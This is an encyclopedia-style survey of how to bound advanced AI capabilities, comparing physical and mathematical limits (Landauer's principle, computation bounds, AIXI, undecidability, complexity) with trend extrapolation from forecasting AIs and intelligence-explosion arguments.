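# Bounding advanced AI capabilities by theoretical limits versus empirical extrapolation

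## Two ways to judge what an advanced AI could do

Forecasters use two methods to judge what future advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do. Some start from the limits that physics, mathematics and the unpredictability of events place on any intelligence. Others compare weaker agents with stronger ones, or this year's AI systems with last year's, and extend the pattern. The two methods often give conflicting results, and most of the conflict is about whether a given limit is close enough to human performance to change a forecast.

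To judge whether a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, could forecast a national election a year ahead, someone reasoning from theoretical limits asks how much anyone could know that early. A party may not have picked its candidate yet, and the scandal or recession that decides the vote may have no visible cause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think that chance makes a large error unavoidable in such forecasts and that good human forecasters already come close to that minimum. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, and they give elections as an example.

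A forecaster who works from evidence looks at how much skill has improved predictions so far. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports a 2015 finding by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. "Superforecasters", the best human performers, could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. If the step from ordinary to excellent humans adds 240 days, a further step might add more. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the essayist Scott Alexander extrapolates from AI progress instead. Forecasting AIs have improved steadily and now roughly equal the top humans, so on trend they should be well past them within a year. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but he admits that he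 has never found a decisive refutation of their prediction about forecasting.

### Capability, ceiling and headroom

A system's *capability* is what it can do on a stated class of tasks with stated resources, such as forecasting elections from public news with an hour of computing time. An *upper bound* is a level of performance that no system, or no system of a stated kind, can exceed. The *ceiling* of a task is the best performance attainable on it, which may be well below any proven upper bound. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the ceiling. *Extrapolation* means predicting what unobserved systems can do by extending a pattern seen in observed ones.

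In the election case, suppose that everything anyone could find out a year ahead supports a 70% chance that the governing party wins. A forecast's squared error is the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% can expect an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is 0.21. This is the *irreducible error*, the lowest expected error that any predictor can achieve with the available information. A forecaster who says 60% can expect an error of 0.22. Her headroom, the most that a superintelligence with only her information could gain on average, is therefore 0.01.

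The ceiling depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose that deeper research could split the elections that look like 70% cases into two equal groups, one with a true chance of 90% and the other with 50%. The best expected error is 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, so the average falls to 0.17. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore claiming both that a lot of chance remains in such events and that trained humans miss little of the information that would reduce it. Someone could accept the first claim and still expect AI to do much better by reading what no human team has time to read.

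The size of the headroom also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) contrasts two measures of reliability, the share of answers a system gets right and the average time it works before making a mistake. A system that improves from 99% to 99.99% gains less than one percentage point but completes a hundred times as many tasks between errors. If it reached 100%, the first measure would be at its maximum and the second would be infinite. A chart of the second measure would show an explosion, even though the system had only eliminated its errors on one set of tasks. Anyone who claims that headroom is large or small should therefore state the unit and explain why it matters.

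The best human performance is also hard to use as a yardstick, because it keeps rising as people use new tools, including AI. Narayanan and Kapoor even deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who act with its help. One fix is to compare AI with people who have only the technology of a given date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses this fix in its own, more demanding definition of superintelligence. The definition requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because, with later technology, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem.

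### Two kinds of low headroom

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), written at the start of an investigation for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes two reasons a task can leave little room to improve on humans. The task may be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, their example, a careful player never loses, and no intellect can improve on that. Or the task may be so hard that even a superintelligence would be bad at it, which they call a "low ceiling". Predicting next week's lottery numbers is an extreme case. Heninger and Johnson think some predictions about human brains also have a low ceiling, though they have no doubt that many other tasks leave ample room to improve on humans.

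An easy task is easy to recognise because the best players score close to perfect. A low ceiling is harder to recognise, because scores are equally poor whether nobody can do well or nobody has found the method yet. For example, people were never good at protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, by unaided thought. It is now on Alexander's short list, with chess and Go, of domains in which AI has vastly surpassed humans, so poor human performance was no evidence of a low ceiling. To establish one, a forecaster needs a separate argument about the task itself, such as a proof that small measurement errors grow until they swamp the prediction.

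### Why a bound is not a forecast

One large advantage of arguments from limits is that they also apply to weaker systems. Heninger and Johnson assume a superintelligence with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, subject only to the laws of physics. If it cannot do a task, no weaker system can either, regardless of how or when engineers build AI.

However, a bound can only rule things out. The speed of light limits how fast signals can cross a computer chip, but nobody can use it to work out how well a chess program plays. If a trend points to one level of performance by 2030 and a proof excludes everything above another, the forecast should be the lower of the two. The proof changes the forecast only if its limit is below the level the trend points to. In the election example, if 0.21 really were the minimum average error, a trend in forecasting scores that pointed to 0.15 would have to flatten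 before it got there. A proof that the minimum was 0.02 would not change the forecast.

Many of the best-established limits are of that second, idle sort. Genewein and colleagues list many of them, from the energy cost of erasing information to problems that no algorithm can solve, but concede that the list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a full human brain. The limits are real, but the list does not show how they would constrain such tasks.

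Extrapolation gives a level of capability and often a date, which planners want, but it cannot guarantee that the pattern will hold. Future systems may also be unlike the ones that supplied the data, which Genewein and colleagues name as the main risk of the method.

### Where progress could stop

So far "ceiling" has meant the best performance on one task. Ord uses the word for a system's general level of intelligence, and asks where progress would stop if AI systems took over designing better ones. He lists six levels. The last column of the table is an inference from his descriptions.

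| Level at which progress stops | What stops it | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an optimal reasoner must run experiments to learn, can lose an unbalanced game, and may face intractable predictions about chaotic systems or other agents | Yes |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The best algorithms on the best hardware still have only so much matter and energy to work with | Yes as a limit on efficiency; the stock of resources can grow, slowly |
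| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows | No: another kind of hardware could lift it |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computation | No: another kind of algorithm could lift it |
| Training data | Existing data lack much information, above all what people cannot put into words | Mostly no, though new data can take a long time to collect |
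| Earlier stalls | The AI that starts the process has flaws that halt it sooner | No: a better starting system could go further |

The second row depends on how fast a civilisation can expand through space. The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. A civilisation that expands at a limited speed fills a sphere whose volume grows only with the cube of time, which is much slower than the exponential growth familiar from computing. Even if a mind the size of a galaxy would be more intelligent than one that runs on a single star, that higher level will stay out of reach for a very long time.

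The permanent levels set what is possible at all, while the temporary ones may determine what happens by 2030 or 2040. People sometimes confuse the two. A slowdown in neural networks would not show that intelligence had reached its limit, and the absence of a fundamental barrier just above the human level does not mean that progress will pass through that level without stalling. Ord points out that people discussing self-improving AI sometimes assume, without saying so, that the process ends only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. The process might stop far lower, and two such processes with different starting points might stop at different levels.

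Early data reveal little about how high any of these ceilings is. If capability A grows in proportion to itself, its growth rate is kA. Ord adds a ceiling at height K by subtracting a drag term, kA²/K, which gives the S-shaped logistic curve. The drag removes a fraction A/K of the growth, so when capability is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one. Few measurements of AI are precise enough to show that difference, and the curve looks exponential until A is a sizeable fraction of K. An extrapolator who sees no bend can conclude that the ceiling is not close on that particular scale, but not much else.

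### From Good's machine to the present

The British statistician Irving John Good framed the modern question in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. His definition compares the machine with the cleverest human and sets no upper limit on its ability. His argument also does not establish how much each redesign would add, so by itself it does not show whether the result would be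 an explosion or a series of shrinking gains.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, brought Good's definition to a wider audience in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and for decades most of the debate was about when the explosion would come and whether anyone could control it. How capable the resulting AI could become received less attention. Heninger and Johnson took up that question in 2023 because they saw writers assume that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. Three years later, the Google DeepMind report presented the two methods together. One approaches superintelligence "from below", by extrapolating from today's systems and trends. The other bounds it "from above", using a mathematical ideal of a perfect learning agent that no computer could run.

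Meanwhile, the systems at the lower end have improved a lot. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. But Genewein and colleagues also find clear weaknesses in continual learning, tasks with very long inputs and robust planning.

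Researchers take several positions. Some accept only the limits of physics and mathematics and expect those limits to lie far above the human level. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large collectives of AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that extra intelligence would help little with many of the tasks people hope or worry about, because the world is too random. An older school reasons from the gaps in intelligence between animals and humans, placing both on one scale and seeing no reason for it to end with us. Others, such as Alexander, extrapolate measured trends until something changes them, and he expects forecasting to show within two years whether anything does. Ord combines the methods by modeling growth toward a ceiling of unknown height.

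## Limits that physics sets on computation

Every AI runs on physical hardware, so anything that limits all computers also limits AI. Physics limits how much a computer can calculate with a given amount of energy, how fast it can work, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit (a single 0 or 1):

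E = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by the MIT engineer and physicist Seth Lloyd, traces this limit to the microscopic laws of motion, which never merge two different states into one. When a computer resets a bit to 0, the information about its old value must therefore move elsewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. Experimenters have since verified the principle, according to *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026), a paper on future communication networks.

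Landauer's limit rules out unlimited erasure on a fixed energy supply. Cooling the computer lowers the energy needed to erase each bit, but on Earth a refrigerator then has to pump the heat into warmer surroundings, which uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. The limit does not apply to steps that lose no information. NOT swaps 0 and 1, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and in principle it uses no energy. AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so a computer that keeps only the output has lost information and must release heat.

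### Limits on speed, memory and communication

A physical system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This is the Margolus–Levitin bound, named after Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations per second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule it contains. Unlike Landauer's heat, this energy only has to be present, and the machine can use the same joule again and again. Sharing it among more processors does not raise the total, because each processor then runs proportionally slower.

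The mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. He divided the energy equivalent of a mass m by Planck's constant h, which gives mc²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin bound avoids that mistake and is four times as high for the same mass.

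The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For a one-kilogram machine ten centimetres across, that is about 10⁴² bits, and no storage technology could exceed it.

No signal travels faster than light, so a message needs at least 2R/c seconds to cross a computer of radius R. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A message between data centres on opposite sides of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, during which an H100 completes about 120 million cycles. A planet-sized computer therefore could not work as one fast, tightly connected system, because its parts would have to do a lot of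 computing on their own between messages.

Lloyd applied these bounds to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Its memory would hold about 10³¹ bits, far below the Bekenstein bound, because Lloyd based the figure on how much information radiation with that energy could carry in a litre. The memory would be a plasma at almost 600 million kelvin, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

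Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. He stresses that nobody can guarantee engineers will ever reach any of these limits.

### What a gigawatt could buy

At the Landauer limit of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, a one-gigawatt data centre could erase 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so a gigawatt of these chips would perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second, even if none of the power went to cooling. The two figures differ by a factor of about 250 million. Newer chips are more efficient than the H100, but by a far smaller factor.

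Part of the gap is unavoidable, because a single arithmetic operation erases many bits. A chip that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and keeps a 16-bit answer, for example, takes in 32 bits and outputs 16. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss at N bits for an ideal circuit with N-bit precision and about N log N for a more realistic one, or 16 to 64 erasures for 16-bit numbers.

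Real circuits lose far more energy because they build up the answer in small steps and discard the intermediate results. By Ho and colleagues' count, a 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors and a 16-bit one roughly 16 times as many, not counting control circuits. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle, though many of them do other jobs. Each switch also needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy to keep random thermal motion from flipping bits. Sending one bit through wires across a chip takes even more, about 600 femtojoules, which is some 200 million times the minimum energy needed to erase it.

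### The nearer limit of silicon

Ho and colleagues estimated how far conventional silicon chips could improve before they run out of room. They add up two costs for each operation:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (C × L × N × V²)

The second term is the energy needed to charge the wires. C is the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L the average length of wire, N the number of wires charged and V the voltage. The estimate comes from many random combinations of values, with each quantity drawn from a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Its central value is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication uses about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

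| Use of one gigawatt | Per second |
|---|---|
| Bit erasures at the Landauer limit, 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 16-bit operations, if each erased only 16 to 64 bits at that limit | 5 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 16-bit operations on the best possible silicon chips (central estimate) | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit operations on H100 chips (2023) | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips is close enough to affect forecasts. Their efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that pace it would reach the estimated limit, a 207-fold gain, around 2044. One standard deviation in that estimate, a factor of five in either direction, moves the date to the late 2030s or about 2050. After that, more computation would require more electricity or another kind of hardware.

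Reversible computing could avoid some of these limits. In 1973, Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only steps that it could run backwards. Such a machine erases nothing, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on its energy use, and it can return most of the energy in its circuits to the power supply. Ho and colleagues exclude such designs from their estimate. If reversible chips worked at scale, the silicon limit and most of the Landauer limit would no longer constrain computing. Correcting errors would still use at least kT ln 2 of energy per faulty bit, and the Margolus–Levitin bound would still cap the speed. Engineers have built small reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones, but nobody has shown that a large, fast one is practical.

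### The case for vast room above humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think the human brain is far from the limits of what physics allows. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, first compares speeds. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it took a thousand sequential transistor steps to do the work of a single nerve impulse, a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. It would also never sleep, and it could copy itself and share experiences with the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the thousand steps cover only transmitting an impulse. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to compute whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised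 if that needed well over a thousand in sequence.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether physical limits could stop AI from speeding up the economy this century. As far as fundamental physics goes, 10⁴⁰ operations a year on Earth look feasible to them. If running a human brain takes about 10²³ operations a year, that is enough for 10¹⁷ virtual workers, or more than ten million for every person alive. They conclude that physical limits are very unlikely to prevent the speedup.

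The figure of 10⁴⁰ is generous. The Earth intercepts about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, and even the best silicon chips, doing 4-bit arithmetic, would need about 40% of that to reach it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a lower ceiling of 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, which assumes that computers use 1% of the Earth's energy flow and run at roughly the silicon limit. Its low-end estimate, 8 × 10³⁴, combines today's world energy use with pessimistic assumptions about chips. At 10²³ operations per brain per year, even that would run about a hundred virtual workers per living person, so the argument still holds with a figure more than 100,000 times smaller than 10⁴⁰.

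Waste heat could become a problem long before computers reach Landauer's limit. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) notes that energy from sources other than incoming sunlight, such as nuclear fuel, adds to the heat the planet must radiate away. More efficient chips do not help if people use the saved energy to run more chips. The paper calculates when growing energy use would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, but warming would cause trouble well before then. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat equal to 1% of incoming sunlight would warm the surface by roughly one degree.

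### How efficient is the brain already?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a machine of its size. In his account, the simple Landauer formula gives the energy needed for a bit that is wrong half the time, and therefore useless. A reliable bit takes up to 50 times more. Nerve fibres also lose energy along their whole length, as wires on a chip do, and he puts the minimum for the brain's wiring at 0.1 to 1 watt. Synapses, the connections between neurons, do something like multiplication using noisy streams of charged particles. Eight-bit precision requires about 100,000 particles per multiplication, which adds a similar amount of power. The whole brain runs on about 10 watts, so by his estimates there is little waste left to remove.

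Cannell was arguing against Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamic limits allow. Their disagreement affects how suddenly we should expect AI to overtake people. If Yudkowsky was right, hardware could improve about a million-fold after AI first matched the brain. If the brain is already close to the limit, AI will reach the human level only after most of the possible efficiency gains have been made, so a sudden leap is less likely.

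*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication does not have to use noisy streams of particles. At the Landauer limit, a digital 8-bit multiplication uses less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that Cannell allows. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell thinks that superconducting or optical wiring is impractical on a chip, but according to the reply, this is an engineering claim that a future inventor could prove wrong. In the comments, Cannell agreed that he should speak of limits for "conventional computation", meaning irreversible machines like today's chips and, in his view, the brain.

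With that correction, both sides' figures can be roughly right. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain for the funder Open Philanthropy gives a best guess of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 10 watts, that is 10¹⁴ operations per joule, so each operation uses over three million times the Landauer minimum for one bit, which is near Yudkowsky's figure. But the best possible silicon chip would be only about three times as energy-efficient as the brain at 16-bit precision and about fifty times at 4-bit precision, which is close to Cannell's figure. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, at the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates, its lead over today's chips grows and the best possible chip's advantage shrinks or disappears.

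Cannell also argues that energy use rises at least in proportion to speed, so an artificial brain as efficient as a human one but running 10,000 times faster would need about 100 kilowatts. A data centre can easily supply that, but removing so much heat from something the size of a brain would be very hard. Memory is another obstacle. He estimates that a single 2021 graphics chip has enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network therefore takes about a thousand chips. Together they can run a thousand copies side by side, so hardware like this makes it easier to run more minds than faster ones.

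None of this limits how capable an AI could be overall, because an AI can use more than 10 watts. Neuroscientists cited in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* expect that adding neurons or speeding them up would soon run into physical limits, but they attribute those limits to neurons and their noisy chemical signals. A gigawatt could power 100 million brains. Even 2023 chips, which are about 70 times less efficient than the brain on Carlsmith's best guess, could use that gigawatt to perform as many operations as 1.4 million brains. Cannell's point still matters for the cost of AI and for how fast machines limited to existing hardware could take over.

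### From operations to capability

Whether a gigawatt data centre can do the thinking of 1.4 million people depends on what its software does with the operations, which the formulas above do not cover. To turn a bound on operations into a bound on capability, a forecaster needs to know how much capability a given number of operations can produce, and nobody knows this.

Physics gives only a very loose estimate even for the brain. One of Carlsmith's methods for Open Philanthropy divides the brain's power consumption by Landauer's minimum energy per bit erased. At 10 watts and body temperature, the brain can erase at most about 3 × 10²¹ bits per second. An AI should therefore be able to match it with at most that many operations per second, provided that each operation can replace at least one erasure. Carlsmith's best guess for the number needed is about three million times lower. No mind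 above the human level is known, so there is not even one data point for estimating what such a mind would require.

How capability grows with computation matters as much as where that growth starts. Genewein and colleagues call the question of how computation translates into capabilities "hard to answer". They leave open whether capability grows in proportion to computation or each equal step in capability takes ten times as much computation as the last. The 207-fold improvement left in silicon would make AI about 200 times more capable in the first case, on whatever scale the forecaster uses, and would add a little over two steps in the second.

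The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, partly because speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. He argues that a dog that thought much faster would still not play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has given a dog thousands of years of lessons, and that the claim remains speculation until someone can test it on a simulated dog. Walsh also points to the many fundamental limits in the universe. Yampolskiy accepts that they exist but thinks they may be too far away to matter in practice. He seems right about the physical limits. The main exception is silicon efficiency, which limits how much computation one kind of hardware can do per joule.

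Physics rules out some brute-force computations. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. If trying each one required erasing a single bit, the search would take all the sunlight reaching Earth for more than 10³¹ years. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, using one operation per key, would need about 500 million times the age of the universe. But these figures apply only if the machine tries every key in turn. The best general quantum search method needs only about 3 × 10³⁸ steps, and a flaw in the cipher might allow far fewer. Complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by their difficulty, studies how few steps a problem can take.

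## Limits that mathematics sets on learning and problem solving

Mathematics limits what a computer can achieve, however many operations physics allows it to perform. Some results bound how well any agent can learn about an unfamiliar world. Others bound how quickly a program can solve a fully stated problem, and a few prove that no program can solve a particular problem.

### A score for general intelligence

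Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on the Google DeepMind report, proposed a formula for intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It adds up an agent's performance on every task that a computer could simulate and gives simpler tasks more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and numerical rewards. A maze with a prize in it is one environment, and chess against a particular opponent is another. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments.
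- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Suppose agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in an environment with a 10-bit program and 0.2 in one with a 12-bit program, while agent B expects 0.5 and 1. The first environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and the second 1/4,096, so A's weighted total is 0.95/1,024 and B's is 0.75/1,024, even though B has the higher unweighted total.

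### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this score, which he named AIXI. It builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K(μ)). These weights are called Solomonoff's prior. After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of environments that predicted that observation well and lower the others. If it has seen "01" fifty times in a row, "repeat 01 forever" keeps most of the weight, because "repeat 01 fifty times, then print zeros" needs a longer program.

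AIXI then picks the plan π that maximises

Σ w(μ) × V(π, μ)

where w(μ) is the current weight of environment μ and V now counts only future reward. It takes the first step of the plan, observes what happens, updates the weights and plans again. It needs no separate rule for exploring. If an unfamiliar door might lead to something useful, that possibility already raises the value of plans that open it.

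AIXI is optimal only on average. As Genewein and colleagues put it, no other agent achieves a higher expected reward across all computable environments under these weights, but another agent may do better in any single environment. For example, a program written for chess would beat AIXI in AIXI's first game. The prediction method's expected squared errors, compared with a predictor that knows the true environment, add up to at most about 0.35 × K(μ) over an unlimited future. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 350.

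Nobody can run AIXI, because assigning the weights requires knowing what every possible program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify them all. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Programs can approximate AIXI, and they improve with more computing time, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for each further gain of the same size. A more sophisticated approximation, built by Joel Veness and colleagues in 2011, learned tic-tac-toe and a simplified Pac-Man.

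AIXI is therefore an upper bound on intelligence as measured on one scale. But nobody knows where humans fall on that scale, so how far they are below the bound is also unknown.

### Three objections to the bound

The Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference computer, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so changing the computer changes K by at most a constant. Enough data make up for a bad choice in pure prediction, but an agent that acts may never collect those data. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter constructed a reference computer that gives AIXI a prior under which any departure from one fixed routine almost certainly leads to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from the routine and never gets the evidence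 that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is subjective.

AIXI also cannot model itself as part of its environment. It considers only computable environments, and because AIXI is not computable, none of them contains it. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that an action will destroy the machine it runs on, or that its opponent is another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension by Meulemans and colleagues in which agents reason about worlds that contain other agents like themselves.

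Finally, the average covers every computable world, and most of those worlds have little in common with ours. This seems the most serious objection for forecasting, because an agent could score close to the maximum and still be mediocre at the tasks people care about, or score far below it and be good at them. Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks of "current and future human interest", but doing so strictly would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

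### Powerful predictors and free lunches

AIXI takes only a few lines to define, but *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that no equally short program could run on a real computer and learn almost anything. For any program that always guesses the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, one can construct a sequence that defeats it by running the program and writing down the opposite of each guess. This recipe is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip its output. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must therefore contain roughly n bits itself. Legg also showed that, for any fixed set of axioms, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that a particular predictor is this powerful, even though such predictors exist.

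This theorem rules out predictors that are both simple and powerful, but it allows powerful predictors that are complex. A trained AI model acquires its complexity from data. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can hold 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the theorem does not rule out larger models. The proof also requires the predictor to succeed on every sequence up to the given complexity, including one built to defeat it.

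The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published for learning in 1996 and extended to optimisation with William Macready in 1997, concern average performance. Suppose a learner has seen the correct label, 0 or 1, for six of the eight possible three-digit binary inputs. The other two inputs can have four combinations of labels. If all four are equally likely, every method of guessing gets one of the two right on average. A learner that extends the pattern in the first six therefore does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite.

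The conclusion assumes that every labelling is equally likely, in which case past cases carry no information about new ones. Solomonoff's prior instead gives simpler worlds more weight, and under it some learners do beat others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data sets are much simpler than random ones and that neural networks also favour simplicity. The theorems therefore allow a learner to be far better than humans in this world, though no learner can be best in every conceivable world.

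### What no program can decide

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "loops". H would be wrong about D in either case, so H cannot exist.

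Better hardware probably would not make unsolvable problems solvable. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine, the simple model of a computer that Turing used in his proof, cannot. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although far more slowly. Fox concludes that an intelligent machine might solve some problems faster but could not solve any of the unsolvable ones.

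However, Turing's theorem applies only to a program that must always answer correctly. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* points out that a program may answer "don't know", and that software engineers already check code with tools that do this. An AI that redesigns itself needs to analyse only the programs it is considering, and it can reject any it does not understand.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that a test that could tell whether any given AI is safely contained would also solve the halting problem, so no such test can exist. Fox disputes that this holds in general. The argument draws on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of the functions that programs compute, and he argues that the theorem does not automatically extend to traits of machines such as being contained or moral.

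### Hard in the worst case

A computer could solve most practical problems by trying every possibility, but this can take too long. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

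If P and NP differ, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem must fail on some inputs. This is a worst-case result, so those inputs may be rare, and people may never need to solve them.

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit each of n cities and return home by the shortest route. Twenty cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours. The problem is NP-hard, and the best algorithms that guarantee an exact answer still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and that many steps is infeasible for a million cities.

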